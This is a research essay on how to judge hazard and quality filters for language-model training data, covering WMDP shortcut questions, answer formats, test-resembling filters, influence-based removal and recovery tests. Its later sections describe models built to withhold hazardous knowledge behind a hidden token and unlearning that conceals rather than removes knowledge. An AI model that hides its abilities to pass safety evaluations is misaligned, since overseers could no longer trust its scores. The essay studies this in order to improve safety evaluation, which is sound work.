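Neither explanation fits DCLM. Its annotators judged documents drawn at random from the pool that the filters would process, so the sample was representative. Li and colleagues suspect that people choose text with too little diversity. A measure that scores documents one at a time can't detect this problem. If a filter kept only good recipes, every document it kept would be labeled correctly, but the trained model would do poorly on subjects other than cooking.

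Li and colleagues didn't test the idea, but other results support it. Nait Saada and colleagues filtered web text for similarity to a collection of mathematical pages and found that accuracy on ARC Easy dropped when the filter became too strict, probably because the selection was too specialised. According to the survey *Data Management For Training Large Language Models* (2023), Gao found in 2021 that aggressive quality filtering can hurt a model on a wide range of tasks, because the filter's objective represents quality poorly.

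Besides diversity, wrong labels can explain the disagreement. Nait Saada and colleagues found that training on text selected by a classifier could produce a better model than training on the trusted set the classifier had learned to recognise, even when that set was large enough to train on. If the text labelled "good" isn't the best text to train on, a filter that matches the labels more closely won't necessarily improve the trained model. I expect this to be a bigger problem for quality filters than for hazard filters.

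A quality label is a guess about how a document will affect a model, whereas a hazard label mostly describes the document's topic.

### When accuracy is informative

Accuracy is most useful for comparing classifiers when they are of the same kind, are tested on a random sample of the corpus they will filter, and have thresholds set to remove the same share of text. Rathi and Radford's comparison met all of these conditions, but Anthropic's F1 scores came from synthetic documents and DCLM's labels were opinions about usefulness. Researchers still compare quality filters by training models on the filtered text. For example, *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) compared classifiers for several languages by training 1-billion-parameter models on 103 billion tokens of each filtered corpus.

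For hazard filters, recall matters most and is the hardest to measure. Chen and colleagues read samples of the documents their classifier had flagged and found that the documents contained the information the researchers wanted to remove. This checks precision, not recall, because reading flagged documents can't reveal the ones the classifier missed. Using the same classifier to label the test text has a similar flaw. Glarou and Jaggi point out that their FineWeb-Edu test sets may share the blind spots of the classifier that filtered their training text, so they also tested on outside papers and benchmarks.

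A direct check would be to label documents that the filter let through. In the example above, the broad filter misses one document in about 4,600 of those it passes, so finding ten misses would take some 46,000 labels. That is fewer than the 75,000 flagged documents that O'Brien and colleagues had Llama label. If the labelling model wrongly flagged 1% of harmless documents, it would add about 460 false misses to the ten real ones, but experts could read that many. The real misses would also show which kinds of document the filter misses, which a training run can show only if its tests happen to cover those kinds.

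## Whether a lower multiple-choice score means less knowledge

Even if a filter caught every hazardous document, the trained model's test score wouldn't directly show what the model had failed to learn. On a multiple-choice test, a model gets some questions right because it knows the answer and others by guessing, and a good guesser does much better than 25%. A simple formula separates the two:

score = *k* + (1 − *k*) × *g*

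Here *k* is the share of questions whose answer the model knows, and *g* is its success rate when it guesses. Suppose an unfiltered model knows 20% of the answers and guesses the rest with 40% success. It scores 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.40 = 52%. The score falls to 40% if a filter removes all of the model's knowledge without changing its guessing, but also if the filter removes no knowledge and reduces the guessing to chance, which is 25% with four options.

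The numbers above are invented but close to the real ones in *Deep Ignorance*, where the strong filter lowered the score on the WMDP biology test from 52.8% to 39.9%.

### Answering without the question

O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest option scores 46% on this test. Both filtered models scored lower, so scores like theirs don't require any knowledge of biology.

O'Brien and colleagues then showed three large models the options without the questions. Llama 3.3 70B got 54.7% right, Llama 4 Scout 51.4% and OLMo 2 32B 50.1%. Llama 3.3 is unlikely to have memorised the test, because its training data reportedly ends in December 2023 and WMDP came out in March 2024. All three models answered 405 questions correctly, or 32% of the test. Random guessing would have produced about 20. If the models' correct answers had been unrelated, their scores would have produced an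 overlap of only about 180, so the models were clearly picking up the same cues. They classed these 405 as shortcut questions and the other 868 as robust.

The robust questions still contain some cues. By subtraction, the three models got between 27% and 34% of them right from the options alone. A model trained to find cues would probably find more. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025), Chandak, Goel and colleagues fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model to choose answers without seeing the questions. It reached 87% accuracy on HellaSwag and 93% on GoldenSwag, a subset of HellaSwag that other researchers had selected to reduce such problems.

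Answering without seeing the question can still require knowledge. Some of the 405 shortcut questions ask what a viral component does and offer four descriptions. A virologist could recognise which description fits a real component and work out the question. Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024), in *Artifacts or Abduction*, found that models sometimes do this. They had Llama 2 70B guess the missing question from the options of a science test and then answer its own question. In 43 cases, it guessed a question that one of the options could answer and chose the right option. In 42% of those cases, the guessed question meant the same as the original. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, found the same strategy in the written reasoning of newer models.

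*BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flaws in multiple-choice tests, therefore uses a narrower definition. It counts a question as having a shortcut only if models pick the right option without seeing the question and also fail to guess what the question was. O'Brien and colleagues' criterion doesn't make this distinction, so their 405 shortcut questions probably include many that test real knowledge of biology.

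A model that can answer without seeing the question may still use the question when it has one. To test this, Balepur and Rudinger (2024), in *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, built a set of 820 common-sense questions. The questions come in pairs with the same two options but opposite answers, so a model that ignores the question can't beat 50%. Twelve models ranked in nearly the same order on this set as on the original tests, with a Kendall's tau of about 0.9. A similar set for hazardous biology would be a good test of a filter, because cues in the options wouldn't help a model answer.

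### How much of the drop comes from shortcut questions

O'Brien and colleagues report accuracy separately for the two groups of questions:

| Filter | All 1,273 questions | 405 shortcut questions | 868 robust questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.79% | 73.33% | 43.20% |
| Strong | 39.91% | 49.14% | 34.68% |
| Weak | 41.16% | 56.79% | 33.87% |

The published percentages can be converted into numbers of questions. The unfiltered model answered 297 shortcut questions and 375 robust ones correctly, and the strongly filtered model answered 199 and 301. The strong filter therefore cost 98 correct answers on shortcut questions and 74 on robust ones:

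share of the drop from shortcut questions = 98 / (98 + 74) ≈ 57%

Shortcut questions make up less than a third of the test but account for more than half of the drop under the strong filter. The share is slightly uncertain because the two group scores imply an overall score of 39.28% for that filter, while the printed score is 39.91%. With the printed score, the share would be about 60%. For the weak filter, the same calculation gives 67 of 148 lost answers, or 45%.

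The strong filter roughly halved centred accuracy on both kinds of question, from 0.64 to 0.32 on shortcut questions and from 0.24 to 0.13 on robust ones, so the results don't support the conclusion that it mostly affected guessing. Compared with random guessing, the unfiltered model got about 196 extra answers right on shortcut questions and 158 on robust ones. If a filter halved both numbers, 55% of the drop would come from shortcut questions, which is close to the 57% observed.

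A loss of biological knowledge could produce this pattern, since it would make a model worse both at answering directly and at reconstructing a missing question. Worse guessing could also produce it, because the robust questions still contain cues. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by showing the filtered and unfiltered models only the options and looking at the questions they guess. If the unfiltered model did better only where it had reconstructed the right question, its advantage would come from knowledge.

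The choice of questions can also affect which filter looks better. The strong-filter model scores lower on the full test, but only because of the shortcut questions, where it is nearly 8 points below the weak-filter model. On the robust questions it scores 0.8 points higher, well within the margin of error. The strong filter discarded more harmless biology in the final phase of training, and that biology may have helped the weak-filter model see which options made sense. If so, part of the strong filter's apparent advantage on the full test comes from lost knowledge of ordinary biology.

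The robust score isn't a pure measure of knowledge either. Removing the questions that are easy for three capable models leaves a harder test, on which any model will score lower. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, for example, got 89% on the shortcut questions and 65% on the robust ones. The robust questions are still better for judging a filter, because models can get fewer points on them from cues.

### Scoring each answer on its own

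In the cloze version, the options never appear together in the model's input, and the evaluator divides each answer's log probability by its length in tokens. Suppose one answer has 4 tokens and a log probability of −8, and another has 10 tokens and a log probability of −15. The first is more probable as a whole, but the second gets the higher score, −1.5 compared with −2.

O'Brien and colleagues used OpenAI's o3 model to find questions that don't work in cloze format. Some have an option that refers to other options, and some ask which option is the worst or the best. Removing 197 such questions left 1,076. The cloze version still includes the shortcut questions that weren't among those 197.

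Both filtered models are at chance on these questions, although they stayed clearly above it with lettered options. This is probably because most of the cues come from comparing options. A model can't pick the longest or most detailed answer if it sees only one at a time. In *Artifacts or Abduction*, models that judged each option separately, without the question, also did worse on ARC and MMLU than models that saw all the options together.

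Another possibility is that the cloze format misses knowledge that the filtered models still have. A model may know a fact and still give a low probability to the test's wording of it. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scores 72% on the full test with lettered options but only 46% in cloze format. Gemma-3 4B beats the unfiltered model by 9 points on the robust questions and is level with it in cloze. Chandak and colleagues measured how well different scoring methods agreed with the true result on hard mathematics problems. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, cloze scored 0.07 and ordinary multiple choice 0.26. Mathematics is an extreme case, because a model usually has to work through a problem before it can answer, but the result is a good reason not to treat cloze as the true measure of knowledge.

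The scores are also subject to sampling error. With 1,076 questions, the 95% confidence interval for the weakly filtered model's 26.8% reaches about 29.4%. A model scoring 29.4% would have kept nearly two-fifths of the unfiltered model's margin over chance. Chance-level cloze scores are strong evidence that the filters removed a lot of knowledge, but much weaker evidence that they removed all of it.

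Some of the filtered models' remaining lettered multiple-choice score may come from real knowledge in documents that no filter of this kind would target. *SHRED* (2026), which proposes an unlearning method, reports that many WMDP questions depend on knowledge outside the collection of papers published with the test. The evidence is stronger for cybersecurity than for biology. A long word from the correct answer appears in the papers for 46% of the cybersecurity questions and 93% of the biology questions, though many of those matches are accidental.

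### Practice with quiz questions

A filter aimed at hazardous biology also removes exams and study guides on the subject. The models trained on the filtered text might have scored lower because they were less used to the multiple-choice format.

To test this, O'Brien and colleagues trained the unfiltered model and the weakly filtered one further on 98,764 multiple-choice documents from MMLU's training set. They first removed any that their list of key terms flagged, so that the extra training wouldn't teach hazardous biology. If the filtered model had only lacked practice, it should have gained more than the unfiltered one. Both gained about 2 points on the robust questions:

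| Model | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.55% | 45.62% | 2.07 |
| Weak filter | 33.87% | 35.83% | 1.96 |
| Gap | 9.68 | 9.79 | |

O'Brien and colleagues conclude that the filtered model most likely scored lower because it lacked the knowledge. They think the extra multiple-choice practice did little because both models had already had plenty. The final phase of training included 8.4 billion tokens from Flan, a collection of instructions and answers with many kinds of multiple-choice question. The extra practice documents came to about 36 million tokens, or 0.4% of the Flan total.

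This makes lack of practice an unlikely explanation for most of the gap, but the comparison isn't precise enough to rule out a small contribution. If a fifth of each model's answers changed between right and wrong during the extra training, the difference between the two gains would have a 95% margin of error of about 4 points. O'Brien and colleagues ran the control only on the weak filter and report results only for the robust questions, so their control results don't explain why the strong filter lowered the shortcut score so much.

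The control also can't restore a biology-specific guessing skill, since the list had removed documents with that vocabulary. Another experiment by the same team suggests that such a skill may exist. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the papers on hazardous biology to contain false information, then added the rewrites to a filtered model's training. They expected lower hazard scores, but the scores often rose. The researchers suspect that the rewrites made the model familiar enough with biological language to exploit cues in the questions. The model may also have learned some true biology, because for the milder version the team told Claude to leave common knowledge unchanged. Either way, a higher score on this test doesn't necessarily mean that a model has learned the hazardous facts.

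### Answers in the model's own words

A free-response test gives the model no options to compare. Chandak and colleagues recommend this format, with a second model checking each answer against the reference. On the mathematics problems, these checks agreed almost perfectly with the true results (0.97), even when the checking model had 1.7 billion parameters.

The medical experiments in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* show why free-response tests matter for filters. All the filtered models scored near chance on two medical exams, but their written answers differed much more. The token-filtered model blamed botulism on bullying, while the document-filtered model correctly linked it to contaminated food but named the wrong bacteria. The exam scores alone would not have shown how much the document-filtered model still knew. Claude Sonnet 4 graded the written answers. Chandak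 and colleagues found that when models grade without a reference answer, they mostly err by marking wrong answers as correct, so fluent errors may have passed too easily.

A model may also write a bad answer because it has lost the ability to write sensibly. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025), which compares 12 unlearning methods, gives an example in which models with the same multiple-choice result wrote malformed, meaningless answers. Rathi and Radford therefore also gave their models ordinary, non-medical instructions, and the filtered models did about as well on those as the unfiltered one.

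Converting the WMDP biology test to free response would be difficult. When Chandak and colleagues converted two other science and general-knowledge tests, they had to drop more than half of the questions, because many had no single clear answer without the options. A 6.9-billion-parameter model might also answer so few of the remaining questions correctly that even a perfect filter could hardly lower its score.

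## Removing text that resembles the test without removing the ability

Even if a filtered model's lower score reflects lost knowledge and not just worse guessing, the model may have lost mainly the knowledge that the test covers. This can happen when people build a filter using examples from documents connected to the test. The filter then removes the tested part of a hazardous subject more thoroughly than the rest, so the score falls further than the ability does.

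A simple formula shows how far the two can diverge. Let *q* be the share of the hazardous knowledge that the test covers, *r*ₜ the share of the tested part that the filter removes, and *r*ᵤ the share of the untested part that it removes. Then

share of the hazardous knowledge removed = *q* × *r*ₜ + (1 − *q*) × *r*ᵤ

The score reflects only *r*ₜ, the share of the tested part that the filter removes. If the test covers 5% of the hazardous knowledge, and the filter removes 80% of that part and 20% of the rest, the model loses 0.04 + 0.19 = 23% of the hazardous knowledge, but the score suggests a loss of 80%.

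Even a short test would give a fair estimate if its questions were a random sample of the subject and the filter's builders had never used them or their sources, because *r*ₜ and *r*ᵤ would then be about equal. Quality filters have the same weakness in reverse, since text chosen for its effect on certain tests raises the scores on those tests the most.

A hazardous ability also involves more than knowledge. The biology questions in WMDP cover six topics, including viral vectors and the history of bioweapons. O'Brien and colleagues note that these questions measure factual knowledge, while the risk may also depend on skills such as interpreting images and using software tools. A filter could remove every fact the test covers and leave those skills intact.

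### What the filters and the tests had in common

The 24,453 documents behind the *Deep Ignorance* filters are biology papers that WMDP's developers published with the test, including some they used to write its questions. O'Brien and colleagues used this collection at almost every stage. They took their list of key terms from 15,231 of the papers and used the same papers as hazardous examples for the classifier. They also used text from the collection in their recovery tests, which measure how readily further training restores the knowledge, and wrote 1,000 new questions from its abstracts.

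Many of the classifier's harmless examples came from a second WMDP collection, which contained 66,360 papers on general biology. WMDP's developers had used keywords to exclude papers on the test's topics, so the collection gave the classifier few examples of harmless research on those topics.

The classifier's training examples also overlapped with the test in format, because the rewritten papers among them included multiple-choice exams on details likely to be unique to each paper. The classifier was therefore trained on about 15,000 exams, covering a set of papers that includes the test's sources. This overlap can't explain most of the drop in score, because the strong filter didn't use the classifier and lowered the score on the robust questions about as much as the weak filter did.

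O'Brien and colleagues are open about using WMDP to define what to remove. But they also infer from the near-chance scores that their filters caught enough of the hazardous text. The scores can show only that the filters caught enough of the text that WMDP's questions depend on.

The amount of text removed is the best evidence against a narrow effect. The strong filter removed about 34.5 million pretraining documents, more than 2,000 for every paper that contributed terms to the list. A published sample of the terms includes "bioinformatics" and Taq DNA polymerase, an enzyme molecular biologists use routinely. Filtering on such terms removes a lot of text on ordinary laboratory methods, so it must have affected much more than the material closest to the test.

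Chen and colleagues at Anthropic calculated their classifiers' F1 scores on Claude's answers to questions from WMDP and MMLU. They then used the same two tests to measure what the models trained on the filtered text had lost and part of what they had kept, and chose the final filter and its threshold by those scores. In their post, they describe the synthetic answers as material for comparing classifiers and don't say whether they also trained the chosen classifier on them.

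The overlap didn't make the result look better in this case, since adding the classifier with the best F1 didn't lower the WMDP score. A classifier can recognise text written in reply to a test without finding the web pages and papers from which a model learns the answers. Choosing the threshold by the test score is the more serious weakness, because a threshold that works for WMDP's questions may work less well for other parts of the hazard.

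### Two filters with the same drop

Two hypothetical filters both lower a hazard score from 53% to 40%. Filter A removes the papers the questions were based on and other text that closely resembles them. Filter B removes the laboratory methods and background science that the ability depends on.

The model trained with filter A can't recall the findings that the questions ask about. It can still plan an experiment, work out why one failed, and apply a method to a virus that the test never mentions. The model trained with filter B has read some of the findings but can do little with them. The two models have the same score, and only filter B has made its model much less dangerous. Other measurements should separate them:

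| Measurement | Filter A | Filter B |
|---|---|---|
| New questions from sources the builders never used | Little change | Falls |
| The same questions in another format | Falls | Falls |
| Practical tasks, such as diagnosing a failed experiment | Little change | Falls |
| Questions on neighbouring hazards | Little change | Falls |
| Loss on independent text about the hazard | Rises slightly | Rises clearly |
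| Tests of ordinary biology | Little change | Falls |

Changing the format helps catch cases where the filter has only made the model worse at exploiting questions that can be answered by shortcuts. It doesn't distinguish A from B, because a model that never learned a fact will miss it in any format.

Loss on independent text takes little compute to measure and works even for models too small for question tests. But the text has to come from a source the filter's builders didn't look at, and its hazardous parts must be identified without the filter. Loss is also an average over every token, so a model can lower it by predicting a field's style and vocabulary without being able to do anything in that field.

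Practical tasks are closest to the real concern but the hardest to use, because small models fail nearly all of them whether or not their training text was filtered.

The last row shows a problem with the usual way of judging hazard filters. Researchers look for a large drop in the hazard test score with little or no drop in the harmless biology score, and filter A beats filter B by those measures. An unharmed biology score is normally a sign of precision, but we would also expect it from a filter that removed only text resembling the test.

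O'Brien and colleagues could run a version of the first check with material they already have. They wrote each of their 1,000 new questions from a known abstract, and a few hundred of those abstracts probably belong to papers that contributed nothing to the list of terms. If the filter lowered scores equally on questions from these papers and from the rest, the drop would not depend on the terms having come from the same paper as the question. The check would still be weak, because all the papers come from one collection and cover similar topics. Outsiders can't do the same with WMDP's own questions, because its developers haven't published which paper each question came from.

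### A narrow filter that looked broad

The protein experiments by Maiwald and colleagues closely resemble the thought experiment. The researchers chose which proteins to remove by virus type, without reference to any test, and measured loss on held-out sequences.

The narrowest filter removed only proteins from viruses that infect humans, which made up 0.11% of the training entries. The broadest removed all viral proteins and their close relatives, or 4.8%. In models with 650 million parameters, the narrow filter raised the average loss on viral proteins by 0.102 and the broad one by 0.161. By that measure, the narrow filter had more than 60% of the broad filter's effect while removing about a fortieth as many entries.

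But the narrow filter had barely reduced performance on the viral families it left in the training data. The average probably looked good because much of the human-infecting group consists of retroviruses, where the unfiltered models' performance had the most room to fall. A developer worried about a different family would have learned almost nothing from the average.

The results for predicting mutations depend just as much on which viruses a test includes. In the largest models, the correlation fell by an average of 0.124 across 31 sets of measurements, and the six sets for retroviruses, where it fell by an average of 0.342, account for more than half of that drop. The filter would have looked very effective in a test of retroviruses alone and useless in a test of influenza alone, where the correlation hardly changed.

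Filtering also lowered the correlation more for measurements of viral fitness than for protein stability. Maiwald and colleagues suggest that some kinds of prediction transfer better from non-viral proteins, which fits the idea that an ability survives filtering when it depends on general knowledge. Proteins aren't text, and each of these models comes from a single training run, so the exact figures matter less than the pattern, which is that removing one part of a hazard left the neighbouring parts mostly intact.

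### Text about a subject and text that causes an ability

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford distinguish text about medicine, which their classifier identifies, from text that makes a model better at medicine, which they want to remove. The two categories overlap heavily, but each includes text that the other doesn't. The same distinction applies to every filter described so far.

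A topic classifier removes a news report on a hospital's finances, which is loosely about medicine but teaches almost none of it. It keeps a general guide to troubleshooting failed experiments, which might help someone grow a dangerous virus although it never mentions one.

Rathi and Radford give an example from GPT-2, an early language model that Radford helped develop. Its developers trained it on English documents, some of which contained short French passages, such as a quoted saying. The model learned enough French for the researchers to elicit basic skills in the language. A filter that removed French documents would have missed all these passages because each was in an overwhelmingly English document.

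*No Safe Dose* (2026) reports a similar problem with models that generate images. Models trained only on images that a safety filter had passed still produced unsafe images at a rate of 16.6%. A stricter filter, which discarded a further 14.7% of the training images, lowered the rate only to 13.6%. Unsafe images that the filter missed don't seem to explain this, because three classifiers not used in the filtering unanimously flagged only 0.1% of the training images as unsafe. The models apparently learned to combine harmless parts into unsafe images. I expect this to carry over to planning and troubleshooting, which also combine ordinary skills, but much less to specific laboratory facts, which a model can't assemble from other facts.

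Rathi and Radford think filtering by subject is a good enough approximation, and their results support this for medicine. Their filtered models scored near chance on medical exams. Those exams had no part in building the filter, so these scores are better evidence of a broad loss of ability than a WMDP score is for a filter built from WMDP's papers. The free-response questions came from another independent source, a set of health questions that people commonly search for.

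Medicine is a favourable case, however, because most of what a medical exam tests is stated outright in medical text. A filter aimed at medical text will therefore also remove most of the text that a model learns the ability from. The ability to carry out difficult laboratory work draws more on text from other fields. Rathi and Radford also complain that existing tests either need abilities that appear only in large models or measure knowledge instead of ability. This makes it hard to study with small models whether a filter has removed an ability or only the text that resembles the test.

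### Removing text by its measured influence

Rathi and Radford propose filtering by influence as future work, as do Chen and colleagues. An influence method estimates how a model's answers to chosen questions would change if a given piece of text had been left out of its training data. A filter could then remove the most influential text, whatever its subject. This might catch the troubleshooting guide that a topic classifier misses. A related method from Engstrom and colleagues selected a sofa advertisement as training text for a reading test.

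The difficulty is that someone has to choose the questions, and the natural choice is the hazard test. The estimates then have two parts:

influence on the test score = influence on the ability + influence on everything else the test rewards

Training text can raise a test score by teaching the ability the test is meant to measure, but also by teaching facts that matter only for these particular questions, teaching cues in the answer options, or giving practice with the format. A filter that removes the text that raises the score most will lower the score very efficiently, but part of the drop will come from losing these other kinds of help. This is a greater risk for an influence filter, which targets the questions themselves, than for a topic classifier built from the test's source papers, which is only loosely tied to the test.

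In *Bergson*, Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) took the strongly filtered model from *Deep Ignorance* and trained it further on 130 million tokens, 85% of them from WMDP's hazardous papers. They then estimated how much each token had helped the model on the robust WMDP questions, and repeated the training without the most influential 10%. Loss on the evaluation rose by 0.062, compared with 0.003 when they removed 10% of tokens at random.

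The 21-fold difference is good evidence that the method finds the tokens that matter for this test, but Quirke and colleagues report no separate hazard test, so it is only weak evidence about the wider ability. A fairer check would estimate influence on one half of the questions, then measure the effect on the other half and on questions from an unrelated source.

Accuracy is another obstacle. The method, MAGIC, works backwards through the entire training process. Its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.98 with the results of retraining a small model 400 times. Three methods that need less of the training history reached 0.39, 0.26 and 0.18. The least accurate of the three scales best to large datasets, so a developer filtering trillions of tokens would probably have to work with poor estimates.

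Work on toxic language includes the kind of held-out test missing here. In an experiment described in *IF-GUIDE* (2025), researchers estimated each training document's influence on one set of toxic passages, removed the most influential documents, retrained a 160-million-parameter model, and tested it on different prompts. The method failed; according to the summary in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026), removing the top 10% of documents cut toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half cut it by 33% but made perplexity 21% worse.

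A modified version did much better. The researchers subtracted each token's influence on non-toxic text, so tokens useful for all writing no longer ranked highly. They then penalised the model during training for predicting the remaining high-ranking tokens, about 2% of the total. On held-out tests, toxicity fell by a factor of 4 to 10 in models of up to 1 billion parameters. Penalising tokens chosen by influence estimates can therefore change a model's behaviour on examples that weren't used to calculate those estimates.

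The same subtraction could help a hazard filter. If a developer subtracted each document's influence on harmless biology questions in the same format, text that mainly teaches multiple-choice technique would drop out of the ranking. General methods and background science would also drop out, because they help with harmless questions too. The filter would then remove less ordinary biology, which would make it more like filter A.

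Influence-based removal would probably make the overlap with the test worse if developers calculated influence on the same questions they used to measure the filter's effect. If the two sets of questions came from separate sources, it could improve on topic filters by finding text that a topic label misses. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* recommends judging every change to the data on the target ability, neighbouring abilities, safety and general language modelling together, without letting a gain on one make up for an unacceptable loss on another. For a hazard filter, a large drop on WMDP could then not make up for unchanged scores on a practical test.

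### Hazard tests from other sources

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a 2026 review, warns that a lower WMDP score doesn't show that a model has lost its hazardous abilities. It lists several other tests developers could use, including the Virology Capabilities Test, ABC-Bench and BioRiskEval. These suit the first and third checks in the table because a filter built from WMDP's papers would have no direct connection to them.

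O'Brien and colleagues have released their models, so other researchers could run such tests. Quirke and colleagues worked with one of the models in 2026, but they used WMDP again. One likely reason is that the newer tests are difficult. The review cites a set of troubleshooting questions on which experts scored 22.1% and a frontier model 43.8%. A 6.9-billion-parameter model with fairly little training would probably get so few right, with or without filtered training data, that comparing the scores would not show the filter's effect.

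Researchers could avoid this problem by writing easier practical questions, on which a small unfiltered model does clearly better than chance, or by training a larger pair of models. Writing easier questions costs far less, and questions on harmless laboratory work would be enough to show whether a filter that lowers factual scores also lowers practical ones.

### When a filter removes too much

A broader filter is less likely to remove only text that resembles the test, but it also removes more harmless science. O'Brien and colleagues print twelve randomly chosen documents that their weak filter removed, two from each of six sources, and none is obviously dangerous. Eight are about biology or medicine, including a review of the causes of Crohn's disease, a question about improving amoxicillin and an encyclopaedia entry on combining antibiotics. The other four are about oil prices during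 the pandemic, a cancelled basketball tournament, protecting software from copying, and translations into French.

The twelve documents aren't representative of the removed text, most of which came from scientific papers, but they suggest that the filter often removes medical information that a doctor or student would want a model to know. Removing the four unrelated documents does the model little harm, because plenty of similar text remains. Removing the medical ones could do more harm, and tests on two MMLU subjects, school and college biology, are unlikely to detect all of that harm.

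A public exchange in 2026 between Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, and Kyle O'Brien centred on this drawback. Greenblatt had drawn attention to a statement by Jerry Wei, who works on safeguards at Anthropic, about why the company had decided against filtering as a defence against chemical and biological misuse. Wei wrote that removing only text directly related to chemical and biological weapons had a fairly small effect on the models' abilities in those fields. He added that broader filtering had mixed results, and that making it work would probably have meant removing so much biology and chemistry that the models became much less useful to scientists.

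O'Brien replied that this was useful but lacked the details needed to judge it. He asked how much related harmless knowledge the models had lost, and whether Anthropic had replaced the removed documents with harmless ones on similar topics. In his own project, extra general biology text had made up for most of the damage. He also asked whether Anthropic had used textbook-like tests such as WMDP and MMLU, or practical tests in which a model acts as an agent on expert-designed tasks.

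The type of test could explain much of the disagreement between Anthropic's disappointing results and the encouraging ones in *Deep Ignorance*. A filter may bring a model's textbook score close to chance while leaving its practical ability largely intact, in which case both results could be right. The models also differed greatly in size and training, which could also explain the disagreement. Wei gave no figures, and neither side had results for the same filtered models on both textbook and practical tests.

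O'Brien also proposed limiting the harm to science by training one model on filtered text for nearly everyone, then training a copy of it on the removed text for registered biologists to use. This would make a broad filter easier to accept, since the people who most need the removed biology would still have a model trained on it.

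## Testing whether further training brings the knowledge back

A model can also score badly on a hazard test because it withholds what it knows. In *Mark, Don't Erase*, Lee, Han and Yun (2026) build such a model with a method they call Token Inoculation. They continued training the model Qwen2.5-14B on biology papers, with a special token before each hazardous sentence. They then trained it to answer hazardous questions when that token came just before the answer, and to refuse otherwise.

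The model's score on the WMDP biology questions fell from 79.2% to 17.9%, while its average on a group of MMLU subjects fell only from 79.7% to 74.2%. The WMDP drop was much larger than the *Deep Ignorance* filters achieved, but the model still had the knowledge and got 80.4% of the questions right when the researchers supplied the token. Typing the token into the question didn't help, because the model then refused 88.8% of the questions, so an outsider who knew the token would still have found almost no hazardous knowledge.

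A score of 17.9% is suspicious because random guessing would earn 25%. It is that low because refusals count as wrong answers. In a free-response version of the test, the model refused 87.9% of the questions, so counting refusals separately would show that they caused the low score. This check wouldn't detect a model that withholds knowledge by answering wrongly. In the same comparison, a model treated with RMU, the unlearning method from the WMDP paper, refused 0.4% of the questions and got 91.2% wrong, as an ignorant model would.

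Lee, Han and Yun designed Token Inoculation for models that stay on a company's servers, and they say it isn't meant to stop anyone who has the model's parameters. Researchers with the parameters can run a recovery test by training the model further and measuring how quickly the knowledge comes back.

### Hidden knowledge and missing knowledge

Suppose two models both score 25% on a hazard test. The first learned the subject in pretraining, and later training taught it not to use that knowledge. Jain and colleagues, in a 2023 paper that O'Brien and colleagues quote, call such a change a "wrapper" around abilities that remain intact. A little more training can remove the wrapper, so the first model's score should rise quickly. The second model never read about the subject, so its score should rise slowly as further training teaches it the facts.

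One objection to this test is that the further training itself teaches the model the removed subject. A model that answers virology questions correctly after training on a thousand virology papers may have learned the answers from those papers. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, add that a recovery time means little without a baseline. If a score recovers after 500 steps, that number alone doesn't show whether the recovery was fast or slow.

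To deal with this, researchers can compare how quickly the model recovers the knowledge with how quickly another model learns it for the first time, or they can train the model on some facts and test it on others.

### Comparing recovery speeds

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) showed in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* that the speed of relearning can reveal knowledge that a model's outputs don't. They trained one model with 100 million parameters on English and Korean, and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only model's predictions in both languages, until the two gave almost identical outputs. When they trained both on Korean text, however, the formerly bilingual model learned Korean much faster.

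They also trained a third model, starting from random parameters, to imitate the English-only model. It learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model did. The formerly bilingual model's parameters must therefore have kept something useful from its Korean training, since imitation alone didn't make the third model learn quickly. The researchers found the same pattern with arithmetic, where multiplication and division were the hidden skills.

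For a data filter, the usual measure is

recovery cost = tokens of further training needed to match the unfiltered model's loss on the removed subject

*Beyond Data Filtering* gives recovery costs for biology in models with 254 million parameters, trained on 3.7 billion tokens of Wikipedia. Biology articles made up 3.7% of that text, or about 137 million tokens. The last column compares the recovery cost with that figure:

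| How the researchers removed biology | Biology tokens needed to recover | Share of the original biology text |
|---|---|---|
| Unlearning (RMU) | 13 million | 9% |
| Filter for biology articles | 85 million | 62% |
| Filter that also removed medicine, chemistry and earth science | 92 million | 67% |
| Confining biology to certain parameters and erasing them | 92 million | 67% |

The unlearned model needed less than a tenth as much biology text as the original model had read, which strongly suggests it had kept most of what it knew. The filtered models needed about two-thirds as much. That is close to learning the subject from scratch, especially since they already knew English and could pick up some biology from articles on other subjects. The two filtered models differed by 7 million tokens, or only 25 training steps, so the experiment is weak evidence that removing neighbouring subjects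 slows recovery.

### Training on some facts and testing on others

Deeb and Roger avoid teaching the model the facts they test by using facts that don't help it guess one another. Learning when a treaty was signed, for example, doesn't tell the model when an unrelated battle took place. They divide the facts into five groups, train the model on four and test it on the fifth. If accuracy on the fifth group rises sharply, the model must have known those facts already, because the training didn't include them.

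They tried this on Llama 3 8B after three kinds of unlearning, with 157 questions in each group. The questions covered the dates of historical events, subjects from MMLU, and a version of WMDP without questions that shared information. To measure the result, they gave the original model the same extra training and calculated

recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model on the held-out facts / accuracy of the original model on the held-out facts

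For knowledge from pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every unlearning method. This rate slightly overstates the recovery because the formula doesn't subtract the chance level. If the original model scores 80%, a model that knew nothing would still have a recovery rate of 31%. A recovery rate of 88% would mean that the unlearned model scores about 70% and has recovered 82% of the original's margin over chance. Even with that correction, unlearning had hidden most of the knowledge and removed little of it.

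The method depends on the facts being independent, so Deeb and Roger checked this with invented people and random birth years. They took a model that had never seen any of these birth years, trained it on four groups of them, and tested it on the fifth. Its best accuracy across several training runs was 31.2%, compared with 25% for guessing. Because they picked the best run, luck probably explains part of the difference.

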